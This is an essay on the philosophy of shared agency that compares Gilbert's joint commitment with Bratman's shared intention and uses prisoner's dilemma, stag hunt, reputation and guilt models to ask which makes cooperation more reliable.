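# Does Genuine Joint Commitment Make Cooperation More Reliable Than Merely Cooperative Behaviour?

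## What is a joint commitment, and how does it differ from cooperative behaviour?

A joint commitment is a commitment that two or more parties make together. None of them can cancel it alone, and each owes it to the others to honour it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has developed the idea since 1989 to explain what people mean when they say they are doing something together, such as taking a walk or painting a room. Merely cooperative behaviour also gets shared work done, but people do their part out of interest, habit or liking, or in return for favours, without being bound to anyone to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether acting together requires a joint commitment. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who works with a partner, whether a person or a software agent, has to judge how much to rely on that partner when something more attractive comes along.

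Suppose Ines and Karl are carrying a heavy table up two flights of stairs. On the landing, a friend calls Karl to offer him a spare ticket for a concert that starts in half an hour.

Suppose first that the two merely cooperate. Karl came home, saw Ines struggling with the table and picked up the other end, because he likes her and had the evening free. They had no agreement, spoken or unspoken, to finish the job. If he now puts his end down and leaves, Ines may be disappointed and think less of him, but he has not broken any commitment he made with her.

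Now suppose that before they lifted the table Ines asked, "Shall we get this upstairs?" and Karl answered, "Yes, let's." Their movements up to the landing are the same as before, but Karl's position after the phone call is different. He can ask Ines to finish tomorrow instead, and if she agrees, he does nothing wrong by leaving. If he leaves without asking, she is entitled to call him back, demand an explanation and rebuke him. A neighbour watching from a doorway may think him rude but has no comparable claim on him.

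People can behave in the same way whether or not they are acting together. In an example from John Searle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be doing something together. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) compares two people who wash the dishes together with two unsociable people who wash up side by side in a cramped kitchen. The unsociable pair may have to coordinate closely, and may politely work around each other, without any joint activity.

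### Gilbert's account

On Gilbert's view, a joint commitment comes about through a psychological process and results in a normative fact, a fact about what the parties ought to do. According to Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, the basic case requires only that each party openly express personal readiness for the commitment to be in place, and that these expressions be common knowledge. This means roughly that each party knows of them, knows that the other knows, and so on. Karl's "Yes, let's" completes the process, and he and Ines are then jointly committed. In less basic cases, people first commit themselves to let one of them decide, as when a wife tells her husband to choose where they go and he says "Okay".

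People can form a joint commitment without words, as long as their readiness is in the open. A small detail could therefore change how we classify the first version of the story. If Karl had caught Ines's eye and nodded as he took hold of the table, Gilbert could well count the nod as Karl's half of a joint commitment.

The parties commit themselves to endorsing a goal "as a body". By this Gilbert means that, through their separate actions and words, they are to emulate, as far as is relevant, a single endorser of that goal. One person with four arms who wanted the table upstairs would pull both ends up the stairs together and turn it at the landing in one continuous movement. Ines and Karl have to coordinate their actions to produce the same effect. This does not create a group mind. Gilbert (2015) says explicitly in *Joint Commitment* that her term "plural subject" means only some people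 who are jointly committed, with no new centre of consciousness.

If Karl had silently decided to get the table to the top, he would have a personal commitment. Acting against it while it stood would be a kind of mistake, but he could cancel it at any time by changing his mind. He cannot cancel a joint commitment alone, because he did not create it alone. By default, the parties must rescind it together. Each also has an individual commitment to do his or her share, which exists only as long as the joint one does.

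Gilbert derives directed obligations, which are obligations owed to a particular party, from joint authorship. She draws on Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand an action with authority is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Ines helped to determine what she and Karl ought to do, so when he steps away from the table she has the authority, or standing, to call him to order as a co-author of that requirement. Gilbert treats the following statements as equivalent: Ines has the standing to demand that Karl continue, she has the standing to rebuke him if he does not, he has an obligation to her to continue, he owes her his continuing, and she has a right to it.

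A person can have the standing to make a demand without being justified in making it. Ines may have the standing to shout at Karl, but she may still do better to ask whether something is wrong. A robber with a gun, by contrast, can enforce a demand without having any standing to make it. Gilbert also denies that these obligations are moral. On her view, two people who agree to commit a crime owe it to each other to do their parts, although morality forbids them to do those parts or to demand them of each other.

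A party therefore needs the other's agreement to leave without fault, with some qualifications. The parties can agree from the start that either may leave. In Gilbert's example, Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together for as long as it suits them both, so Fred has no grounds for complaint when Patty announces that she is stopping. Incapacity is another special case. If Karl's back gives out, he will simply say that he has to stop. A party may also be morally permitted, or even required, to leave without the other's agreement, for instance to help someone who has collapsed in the street.

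### Bratman's account

Michael Bratman, Gilbert's main interlocutor for three decades, tries to do without this machinery. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention, the thing that makes acting together intentional, out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. His conditions, applied to the table, are these:

- Ines and Karl each intend that they carry the table upstairs.
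- Their intentions interlock. Each intends that the carrying come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out tricking or forcing the other into it.
- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way. If Ines plans to take the table up legs first and Karl plans the reverse, they will look for a plan that both can carry out.
- Their intentions are interdependent in persistence. Other things equal, each goes on intending the joint activity if, but only if, the other does.
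- All of this is out in the open between them.

Persistence interdependence can have several grounds. The activity may be worth doing only together, or neither party may be able to do it alone, as with a heavy table. An exchange of promises may also morally oblige each to continue while the other does. Bratman treats promises as one possible ground, not as part of what shared intention is.

For Bratman, the commitment belongs to each individual. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, a draft on small-scale cooperation, Bratman (2008) writes that "an intention-like commitment to our activity" is at work in each participant's practical thinking. The norms of individual planning govern this commitment. A person's intentions should be consistent, lead to timely choices of means, and resist casual reconsideration. Because the content of Karl's intention includes Ines's contribution,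 he is already under rational pressure from these norms to help her if her grip slips. If he keeps the intention and wanders off regardless, he is irrational. For Bratman, showing that he has also wronged Ines requires a further moral argument about assurance, reliance or promising.

Bratman uses three cases to support separating shared intention from obligation. In the first, two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist of self-interest, sing a duet after each has announced that neither owes it to the other to continue. In the second, one person coerces another into a shared task. In the third, a group carries out an atrocity together. He argues that in versions of each case there is shared intention but no obligation to perform. Gilbert can answer the last two because the obligations she describes are not moral, and so do not depend on the activity being decent or freely chosen. She can treat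 the singers much as she treats Patty and Fred, as people with an unusually permissive understanding about leaving. These answers are consistent, but an obligation that holds even under coercion or in an atrocity is much less than what most people mean by the word, and it gives a decent person little reason to perform in those cases.

Other critics surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt whether joint commitment, which Gilbert leaves unanalysed, explains mutual obligation or only redescribes it. Many also find the ban on unilateral withdrawal too strong and would accept a commitment that one party may end when circumstances change. The dispute is unsettled. Butterfill points out that after three decades the literature contains no generally accepted counterexample to Bratman's conditions, and that people could deliberately follow more than one theory of shared intention.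 Gilbert and Bratman also disagree about which of their structures would better withstand an offer like Karl's concert. The usable difference for comparing kinds of partner is whether each treats the other as someone to whom they owe performance.

### Cooperating without a commitment

Several quite different motives can stand behind merely cooperative behaviour, and each tends to give way under different conditions.

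The simplest basis for cooperative behaviour is aligned interests. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes up David Hume's example of two men who row a boat together without having exchanged promises. Each wants to cross and neither can get anywhere alone, so each does best to row as long as the other does. The cooperation lasts while their interests coincide, but it may stop if one rower notices a friend on the near bank and no longer wants to cross.

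Habit and goodwill can keep people cooperating even when self-interest does not. Gilbert describes someone who regularly gives food to a homeless person near her house without having promised to continue. The recipient comes to rely on the food, and the giver may then have a moral reason to continue. Gilbert might call that a moral commitment, but it is not a commitment of the will, because the giver never decided to continue. A habit depends on its usual cues, and goodwill can fade, so a house move or a quarrel might end the arrangement.

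Conditional reciprocity is cooperation in return for cooperation. Hume observed that he could do a service for someone he did not care about, because he foresaw that the person would return it to keep the exchange going. Such cooperation can be very steady between neighbours who expect to meet for years, but it weakens when one of them is about to move away.

Real partnerships mix all of these, often with commitments as well. Hume says his rowers act by "an agreement or convention", and Gilbert thinks that agreements and conventions have joint commitments at their core. Interpretationists, who hold that an agent has a commitment whenever attributing one predicts its behaviour well, would draw the boundary between joint commitment and merely cooperative behaviour in yet another place.

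### What reliability means

Reliability here means how likely a partner is to do its part across the circumstances that may arise, including those in which it would gain by not doing so. A good record is weak evidence of reliability if the partner was never tested. Karl may have helped with furniture on twenty free evenings, but we learn little from that about whether he will help on the evening of the concert.

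In an invented example, one partner finishes the job 99% of the time when there is no better offer and 20% of the time when there is one. A second partner is equally reliable without a better offer, but still finishes 80% of the time when there is one. If better offers come on one occasion in ten, the two partners look similar overall, finishing about 91% and 97% of jobs. If offers come half the time, the figures fall to about 60% and 90%. Any comparison of committed and merely cooperative partners therefore depends on how often they are tempted to leave, and how strongly.

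A commitment might improve cooperation in four ways. *Persistence* is continuing to do one's part under temptation. *Predictability* is how well the partner can foresee what one will do, and someone can be predictable without being persistent. If Karl always leaves for a concert and never for anything else, Ines can predict when he will leave and plan around it. *Repair* is what one does to make up for a lapse, such as apologising, returning to the task or offering to carry the table tomorrow. *Answerability* is being open to the partner's rebukes and demands for explanation or redress.

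On Gilbert's account, only answerability follows from the definition of a joint commitment. The other effects depend on what people do with the commitment. Gilbert allows that the parties to a collective goal may have contrary private goals. In her example, Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but she secretly plans to provoke a quarrel halfway and he plans to complain about his knee. They are jointly committed to walking to the bank even though neither intends to get there. Gilbert adds that a collective goal gives each party a reason to act, even without a matching personal goal. How often people act on that reason is an empirical question.

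### Two games and cheap talk

Experiments on cooperation usually rely on simple games, and two recur throughout the literature. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a common set of payoffs in points. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 (the temptation), and the cooperator gets 0 (the "sucker" payoff). Each player gets 3 if both cooperate (the reward) and 1 if both defect (the punishment). The first number in each cell below is the row player's.

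| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, it yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3. The ordering of the payoffs, from highest to lowest (temptation, reward, punishment, sucker), defines the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). With these numbers, players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than players who both cooperate, since 5 and 0 average 2.5.

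Taking turns does not remove the problem. Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. The other foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests. Ines and Karl would be in the same position if she had a table to move tonight and he had one to move tomorrow.

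Repeating the game helps more. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, and that each player is either a defector, who always defects, or a reciprocator, who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Two reciprocators can expect 7.5 points each in total. A defector playing a reciprocator gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 6.5. Cooperation is now the best reply to a reciprocator, though defection is still the best reply to a defector. Skyrms does this calculation with slightly different payoffs and concludes that the prospect of future dealings turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

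The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms sets the values at 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, nobody gains by deserting a partner who keeps hunting the stag. But each hunter needs to trust the other, because the stag is a better bet than the hare only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hunt it too. Carrying a table is naturally a stag hunt, since the table goes up only if both people lift. The concert ticket changes Karl's payoffs. Once his evening out is worth more than 4 to him, he does better to leave whatever Ines does. This is still not a prisoner's dilemma, because only Ines is worse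 off when he leaves.

Players can often talk before they choose. Economists call their messages cheap talk when sending them doesn't change the payoffs and nothing enforces them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. In a single prisoner's dilemma between selfish players, a promise to cooperate leaves the payoffs unchanged, so defecting remains the better choice for the player who made it. In the stag hunt above, a message can give the players the trust they lack. A hunter who plans to take a hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so he gains nothing by announcing "stag". If he had a slightly better chance of catching hares while the other hunter pursued the stag, he would have a reason to mislead, and his announcement would be less credible.

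"Shall we?" and "Yes, let's" are cheap talk by this definition, but on Gilbert's account they are enough to create a joint commitment. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents such exchanges as a response to the temptation to opt out, because they entitle each partner to rebuke the other. This entitlement is not in the payoff table, so it changes the game only if players care about it, either because they dislike being rebuked or because they do not want to let a partner down. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these feelings would have to reduce the value of betraying a cooperative partner by more than 2 points before keeping one's word became the better choice.

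## Is a joint commitment more stable than matching personal intentions?

In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert (2022) argues that a joint commitment is more stable than matching personal intentions. She imagines a buyer called Dee who wants human-like creatures that will carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets well and, in their free time, play together nicely. Two firms bid for the order, and each builds its creatures according to one philosopher's theory. Gilbert borrows Bratman's method of "creature construction", in which a philosopher designs imaginary agents part by part to see what each part contributes.

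The Bratman firm offers individual planning agents whose intentions fit together as Bratman's conditions require. Dee notices that each creature's intention depends on the other's, but that each creature still controls its own. Personal intentions can fade, and their owners can cancel them, so one creature might find something it would rather do and put the table down. The firm's representative offers to add a moral sense but cannot guarantee the results, since a creature might adopt an egoist morality like Ayn Rand's and leave whenever it liked.

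The Gilbert firm's creatures understand what a joint commitment is and can make one. Dee expects them to be more reliable, but worries that they will live in fear of each other's rebukes. The representative replies that if one creature is struggling, help or encouragement may work better than a rebuke, and that the creatures owe each other that help too. Dee, who cares mainly about efficiency, signs.

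### The argument in steps

1. The owner of a personal intention can cancel it at will.
2. Bratman's shared intention consists of linked personal intentions.
3. So either party can end the shared intention by changing his or her mind.
4. Neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to act on it.
5. Parties who understand this have more reason to go on than parties who have only personal intentions.
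6. So creatures that make joint commitments are more likely to carry on when one of them would rather stop.

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, defends the first five steps at length and concludes that the commitments in her account have "a greater stability in terms of revisability and rescindability". This means that the commitment is hard to get rid of, but Dee wants to know how often the table will reach the top of the steps.

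In one of Gilbert's own examples, a joint commitment remains in force after one party stops acting on it. Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops. When she slows down, he mildly rebukes her, and she apologises and speeds up. Later she announces that she is not going any further. Rom may well think that she can't just decide that, because they are on their way to the shops. On Gilbert's view he is right, but Queenie can still decide not to act on their shared intention. Rom's standing to rebuke her was enough to make her speed up earlier, but it did not keep her walking.

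### What holds Bratman's creatures to their plans

Step 3 understates how stable personal intentions are. In Bratman's example, someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month starts looking for a ticket and stops considering Paris. She is then under rational pressure not to reconsider the trip unless she learns something new. She can still cancel it on a whim, but she could then be criticized as irrational.

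Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre to explain what is wrong with switching plans in this way. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he cannot rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay and later decides to fight. Each decision fits something he values, but by switching he governs his own life over time less fully than if he had stuck to the first. The case is different for a law student who moves from criminal law to tort law because of new information, since sticking to the old plan might be mere stubbornness. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, calls the resulting view "a modest plan conservatism".

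Rational pressure of this kind is modest, which limits how reliable it makes cooperation. It protects Ines if Karl gets bored on the landing and idly wonders whether he would rather be at home. But if someone phones to offer him a concert ticket, he has new information and can reconsider without being irrational. He may then choose the concert over moving the table.

Work on willpower suggests a further weakness in personal intentions. According to *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, all intentions resist reconsideration to some degree, but people form resolutions specifically to withstand an obstacle or temptation, not for ordinary choices such as making pizza rather than pasta. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a doubt even about resolutions, if they consist of an intention and a second intention or desire to stick to it, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.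 *Guard against temptation* adds that either resisting or giving in can be instrumentally rational. These difficulties do not favour Gilbert, because a joint commitment also has to motivate someone who is thinking about the concert.

Interdependence gives Bratman's creatures some extra support. If Karl wants the table upstairs, he cannot slip away and let Ines finish the job. Each can therefore trust the other, to some extent, to continue for as long as he or she does. But if one partner drops the intention, the other is set to drop it too, and interdependence does little to hold a partner who no longer cares about the result.

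Interdependence may not come with every shared intention. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a largely sympathetic commentary on Bratman, Ludwig argues that interdependence helps keep a shared intention stable but isn't part of what a shared intention is. When the stakes are high, people might reasonably form the interlocking intentions with little confidence that these depend on each other, and if they succeeded, they would still have acted together. If Ludwig is right, Dee would have to secure interdependence in addition to a shared intention.

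The remaining support is moral. By saying "Yes, let's", Karl gave Ines an assurance, and she lifted her end of the table relying on it. Bratman thinks that obligations grounded in assurance and reliance are common when people act together, as are broader pressures to be helpful and courteous. Both can help the partners stick to their intentions. The hard cases for him are activities that are trivial or rest on deception.

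Dee discounts all this because one of Bratman's creatures might read Ayn Rand and reason its way out of its moral sense. But a creature from the Gilbert firm could read her too. It would still understand that it owed its partner performance, but it might not care. Gilbert assumes that her own creatures will act on their understanding of joint commitment, but she doesn't assume that Bratman's will act on their moral sense. A fair test would make the same assumption about both.

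### Two faces of acting together

In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) responds to Gilbert by suggesting that our everyday idea of acting together contains a rough understanding both of what acting together is and of what people who do it normally owe each other. Gilbert builds these obligations into her account of the activity, whereas Bratman treats them as a separate question. The obligations often help to sustain the intentions, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer either directly from the other.

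Bratman illustrates this with a string quartet, in which he would match his cello part to the viola part because he intends that they play the piece by responding to each other. Neither player needs to think about obligations. The example is persuasive about coordination but weaker evidence about reliability, because everyone in the quartet wants to play. It gives little indication of what the violist would do if offered a better-paid engagement on the same night.

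Gilbert thinks obligations based on expectations and reliance arise too late, because the joint commitment already obligates the parties. Rom needs only to say that they are on their way to the shops, not that he was counting on Queenie. Surveys could partly settle whether most people share his reaction, but the answer matters less to Dee than to the two philosophers. A creature that honours obligations arising from reliance will carry a table as dependably as one that honours obligations contained in the joint commitment. Dee would notice a difference only where one obligation existed without the other, perhaps in the minute after an agreement, before anyone had relied on it.

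### An agreement that neither party means to keep

The two theories differ more sharply over the case of Marta and José, who agree to walk to the bank while each secretly plans to cut the walk short. Gilbert grants that their private plans make them less likely to get there, but she thinks their collective goal may still outweigh them. She points out that "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward, whatever that person's own goals.

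Bratman replies that neither Marta nor José intends that they walk to the bank, so they have no shared intention of the kind he describes. Their actual intentions can explain why the walk breaks down. Their agreement may give each of them grounds for criticising the other, and they might come to intend to keep walking if they recognised an obligation. Until then, the joint commitment explains none of their behaviour.

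Someone watching the first half of the walk would see nothing odd. Marta has to get about halfway before she starts her quarrel, and José has to walk for a while before his knee can plausibly hurt. Their secret plans can explain why they walk as well as why they stop.

Bratman seems to be right about the behaviour. If two people can be jointly committed with almost no chance of finishing, then knowing only that they are jointly committed is not enough to judge how reliable they are. Knowing that each sincerely intends that they reach the bank would be a better guide, because personal intentions guide action, although a change of mind can end them. A joint commitment can outlast a change of mind but may have no effect on what anyone does.

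Gilbert might try to rule out insincere agreements, since she says that each party must really be ready for the joint commitment as well as express readiness. Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, test this reply with a story in which a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge. The volunteers all publicly agree to do their part, but each is secretly a conscientious objector. They lose equipment and mix the concrete wrongly, and the bridge is never finished. If real readiness requires an intention to build, these volunteers were never jointly committed. So Kopec and Miller change the story so that the volunteers start out sincere and turn to sabotage only when they learn that the war is unjust. An army waiting to cross the river would be no better off in this version. Kopec and Miller also find it hard to see why personal intentions should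 matter so much in setting up a shared intention and so little in maintaining it.

Kopec and Miller also describe a case of successful cooperation that, they argue, involves no joint commitment. A shop manager offers two strangers a $500 gift certificate each if they can bring four sundae ingredients to a checkout within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can talk. Each runs to the nearer side of the shop, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. If one of them had wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, since she had never agreed to take part. Gilbert could reply that the glance was an expression of readiness. Even so, they were in a stag hunt, so the prize is enough to explain why they both ran.

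### From "ought to" to "will"

In Gilbert's account, parties to a joint commitment ought to conform to it, other things equal, whatever their contrary inclinations. We can expect them to conform only if they keep the commitment in mind and are moved by it when something better comes along. Gilbert mentions fear of rebuke, reluctance to let others down and loyalty to the team as possible motives. For joint commitment to be more stable than matching personal intentions, these motives must also add something to what already keeps Bratman's agents cooperating.

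Suppose, for illustration, that a planning agent with no moral sense carries on with a job 70% of the time when a better offer comes up. If an understanding of joint commitment keeps it at work on half of the occasions when it would otherwise have left, it will carry on 85% of the time. If the understanding never makes a difference, the figure stays at 70%. If the Bratman firm can supply a moral sense that brings its own creatures up to 90%, they will carry on more often than the ones Dee bought.

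Gilbert's conclusion also depends on what counts as rational. In *Rationality in collective action*, Gilbert (2006) argues that a suitable collective intention resolves the prisoner's dilemma for people who are rational in a broad sense, rather than in the technical sense of game theory. She interprets the payoffs as the players' inclinations, so the 5 points for betraying a cooperative partner measure only what a player feels drawn to, and a joint commitment can still require cooperation. In standard game theory, the payoffs already include everything the player cares about, so if defecting still scores higher, a commitment gives no further reason to cooperate. Gilbert's solution therefore works for players who let a joint commitment override their inclinations, and Dee needs to know whether her creatures do this.

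*On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment* (2016) raises a related objection, using Michael Bacharach's game-theoretic analysis of group agency to argue that Gilbert's account requires obliterating individual preferences and individual rationality. If that is correct, her creatures would resist temptation because their own preferences no longer counted. The phone call is a problem because Karl's preferences still count.

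Even if Gilbert established all of these premises, Dee's contract would have a gap. If both creatures grow tired of the table, they can release each other and go off to play without either wronging the other. In Gilbert's story, the owner decides which joint commitments the creatures enter. Dee would also need a say in when those commitments end, perhaps by becoming a party herself. Ines is already a party, so only she can release Karl.

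## Why keep a commitment once breaking it pays?

If Ines refuses to release Karl, he remains bound to her, but the concert still starts in half an hour. Unless something will make him pick up the table again, Ines has no good reason to expect him to keep the commitment, and she may do better to leave the table at the foot of the stairs. Commitments help people rely on each other only if they are credible. Michael notes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* that it is not well understood how people judge how committed they and others are.

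### Hume's farmers

Hume's *Of the obligation of promises* poses the problem with the two farmers described earlier, here called Ada and Ben. Ada's corn is ripe today, and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, if Ben helps Ada today, she will get 5 for staying at home tomorrow and only 3 for helping him. Ben foresees that she would stay at home, leaving him with 0. He would get 1 by not helping her, so he leaves her to work alone, and both end up with 1.

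The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a stag hunt played in turns does not have this problem. Once one hunter has done his part, the other does best by doing hers, and he can foresee that. The farmers fail because they both know Ada will be tempted.

Ada could promise to help, but Hume asks what would make her keep the promise. His argument runs as follows:

1. An action can be a duty only if human nature contains some motive that could produce it.
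2. That motive cannot be the sense of duty, which presupposes that the duty already exists.
3. People help the miserable out of humanity and care for their children out of affection, but apart from a sense of duty they have no natural inclination to keep promises.
4. So promises have no natural obligation, and their force depends on human conventions.

Hume finds it mysterious that an act of will could create an obligation, and compares the idea to transubstantiation. Gilbert could reply that a joint commitment takes more than one will, and that the obligations she describes are not moral. But his question about motives also applies to her account, because she does not explain when people will do what they owe each other.

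Bratman's account has a different gap. The norms of individual planning would not hold Karl to his plan once he heard about the concert, and they do not secure Ada's help for Ben once her corn is in the barn and helping him no longer serves anything she values. Nor do they explain why it should matter that she told Ben about her plan. Bratman can add that Ada's assurance puts her under a moral obligation, but then he also needs to explain what motivates her to honour it.

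### Contracts and fines

Ada and Ben could sign a contract that fines anyone who fails to help. A fine of more than 2 points would be enough. Ada would then get less than 3 for staying at home after Ben helped her, so she would return the help. Ben could therefore safely go first. Even if they had to choose at the same time, each would do better by helping, whatever the other did.

*Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* classifies such arrangements as coercive solutions, in which people impose outside sanctions on themselves to overcome temptation. It contrasts these with psychological solutions, in which people change their own dispositions.

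Coercive solutions need someone who is willing to enforce them. If taking Ada to court would cost Ben more than he could recover, his threat to sue is no more credible than her promise to help. A fine may also turn out to be too small. For example, a fine of 3 points would not keep Ada to her promise if an offer of paid work raised the value of not helping from 5 to 7. People also rarely draw up contracts for everyday tasks such as carrying a table upstairs. Where a fine does work, it would work just as well if Ada felt no commitment to Ben.

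### Repetition and reputation

The farmers may also keep their word for the sake of later harvests. Suppose they now choose at the same time each season, and each helps until the other fails to, then never helps again. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a farmer gives next season's payoff relative to this season's. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next season.

- Helping every season is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ).
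- Betraying the other now is worth 5 + δ + δ² + …, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Helping is at least as good as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ is at least one half. With a 60% chance of another season, as in the earlier example, the threat of permanent defection is enough to make helping worthwhile. With a 40% chance, helping is worth 5 points and betrayal about 5.7, so the threat fails.

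This works even if neither farmer has committed to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the suggestion that the prospect of meeting again explains why people are more courteous in villages than in large cities and tip better in local restaurants.

This kind of protection fails when the temptation is large enough. At a discount factor of 0.6, always helping is worth 7.5 points, while a farmer who defects once gets the immediate gain plus 1.5 points from all later seasons, so he will resist a single temptation worth up to 6 points. At a discount factor of 0.9, he will resist one worth up to 21.

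On Hume's account, a promise gives people more to lose if they fail to act. People have agreed on a form of words by which a speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if she fails. If Ada stays at home after promising not to, anyone who hears about it has a reason not to deal with her, whereas without the promise only Ben may hold it against her. Self-interest thus first binds people to keep promises, and a moral sentiment joins it later, with the help of education and politicians.

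A breach that nobody discovers does not damage a reputation, and reputation is also a weaker incentive when both sides know which round will be the last. Suppose both know that Ben will sell his farm after the tenth harvest. In the tenth season they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In the ninth, they know that they will both defect in the tenth whatever they do now, so they defect then too. By the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, they defect in every earlier season as well.

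The argument makes the strong assumption that each farmer is certain the other is rational, and remains certain even after several seasons of help that a rational player would supposedly never have given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people in long games with a fixed end behave much like people in games without one, except in the last few rounds. Game theorists have also shown that a slight belief that the other player might be a reciprocator can support cooperation until near the end. In practice, a known end seems to damage cooperation mainly in the final rounds. Ines still faces that problem if Karl is moving to another country in the morning.

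Repeated interaction with no known end makes it possible for selfish people to cooperate but doesn't ensure that they will, because defecting is still the best reply to a defector.

### Guilt and the advantage of blushing

Guilt can hold people to a commitment when nobody will find out, or when the partners will never meet again. The economist Robert Frank argues that emotions help people keep commitments they would otherwise gain by breaking. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush may embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but that being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to be trusted. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that Frank's later book treats guilt as a constraint on people who could gain by cheating. Anger drives victims to punish cheats even when doing so leaves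 the victims worse off, so it could make Ben's threat to sue credible.

Suppose that betraying a cooperating partner carries an inner cost c, and that a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma:

- Cooperating is worth 3p.
- Defecting is worth (5 − c)p + 1(1 − p).

Cooperating is best when p is at least 1/(c − 1), for values of c above 2. With c = 3, a player needs to think the partner at least 50% likely to cooperate. With c = 5, 25% is enough. A cost below 2 is never enough. If both players have an inner cost of 3, they face this game:

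| Inner cost of 3 | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, or assurance game. Each player still needs to trust the other, because she would feel guilty only about betraying someone who did his part. If she felt equally guilty about breaking her word to a partner who had broken his, she would cooperate whatever he did.

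Guilt can also deter defection in the last round. If Ada and Ben both have a guilt penalty of 3 and know this about each other, the tenth harvest is itself an assurance game, in which they can cooperate. The argument for defecting in the earlier seasons then fails, because it depends on defection in the tenth being certain.

When the farmers move in turn, only Ada's conscience matters, because Ben goes first. Once he has helped her, her conscience lowers her payoff for staying at home by 3 points, from 5 to 2, so she helps him and gets 3. If Ben thinks she has such a conscience with probability g, helping her is worth 3g to him and staying at home is worth 1, so he should help if g is at least one third. Ada also benefits from her conscience. It will keep her from getting 5 points tomorrow, but if Ben knew she had none, he would not help her and she would get only 1. Prospect's *Virtue is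 a grace* stresses Frank's distinction between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward, which applies here.

The argument then depends on whether people can tell who has a conscience. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined three new studies with three earlier ones, including the original by Frank and two colleagues. Students talked in groups of two to four for 10 to 30 minutes. They knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. After talking, they predicted each other's choices. The odds that they predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). One of the three new studies found no sign that the predictions were accurate.

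This is better than guessing but gives a partner limited help. Suppose that 60% of people cooperate, and that players expect cooperation from 75% of those who will actually defect. If the odds of expecting cooperation are 2.2 times as high for those who will cooperate, players would expect it from about 87% of them. A favourable impression should then raise a player's estimate of the chance that a partner will cooperate from 60% to only about 63%. An unfavourable impression is more informative and should lower the estimate to about 44%.

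Imitation may also keep such signals from becoming much more reliable. In *The Rational Bully*, Friedman argues that if everyone were honest, employers would have no reason to check for dishonesty. A moderately competent liar could then collect the higher wage paid to honest workers while still profiting from dishonesty. People check more carefully as liars become more common, so some dishonesty survives.

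*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) also raises a game-theoretic objection to Frank's theory. It accepts that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but denies that they can do so in prisoner's dilemmas. It treats emotions as social signals that help people settle which game they are playing. The disagreement is partly about how to describe the game. If utilities simply measure how people are disposed to choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, guilt that would change Ada's choice is already part of her payoffs, so she never faced a prisoner's dilemma. Ben can expect the same help whether or not the game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

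### Resolute choice and constrained maximisation

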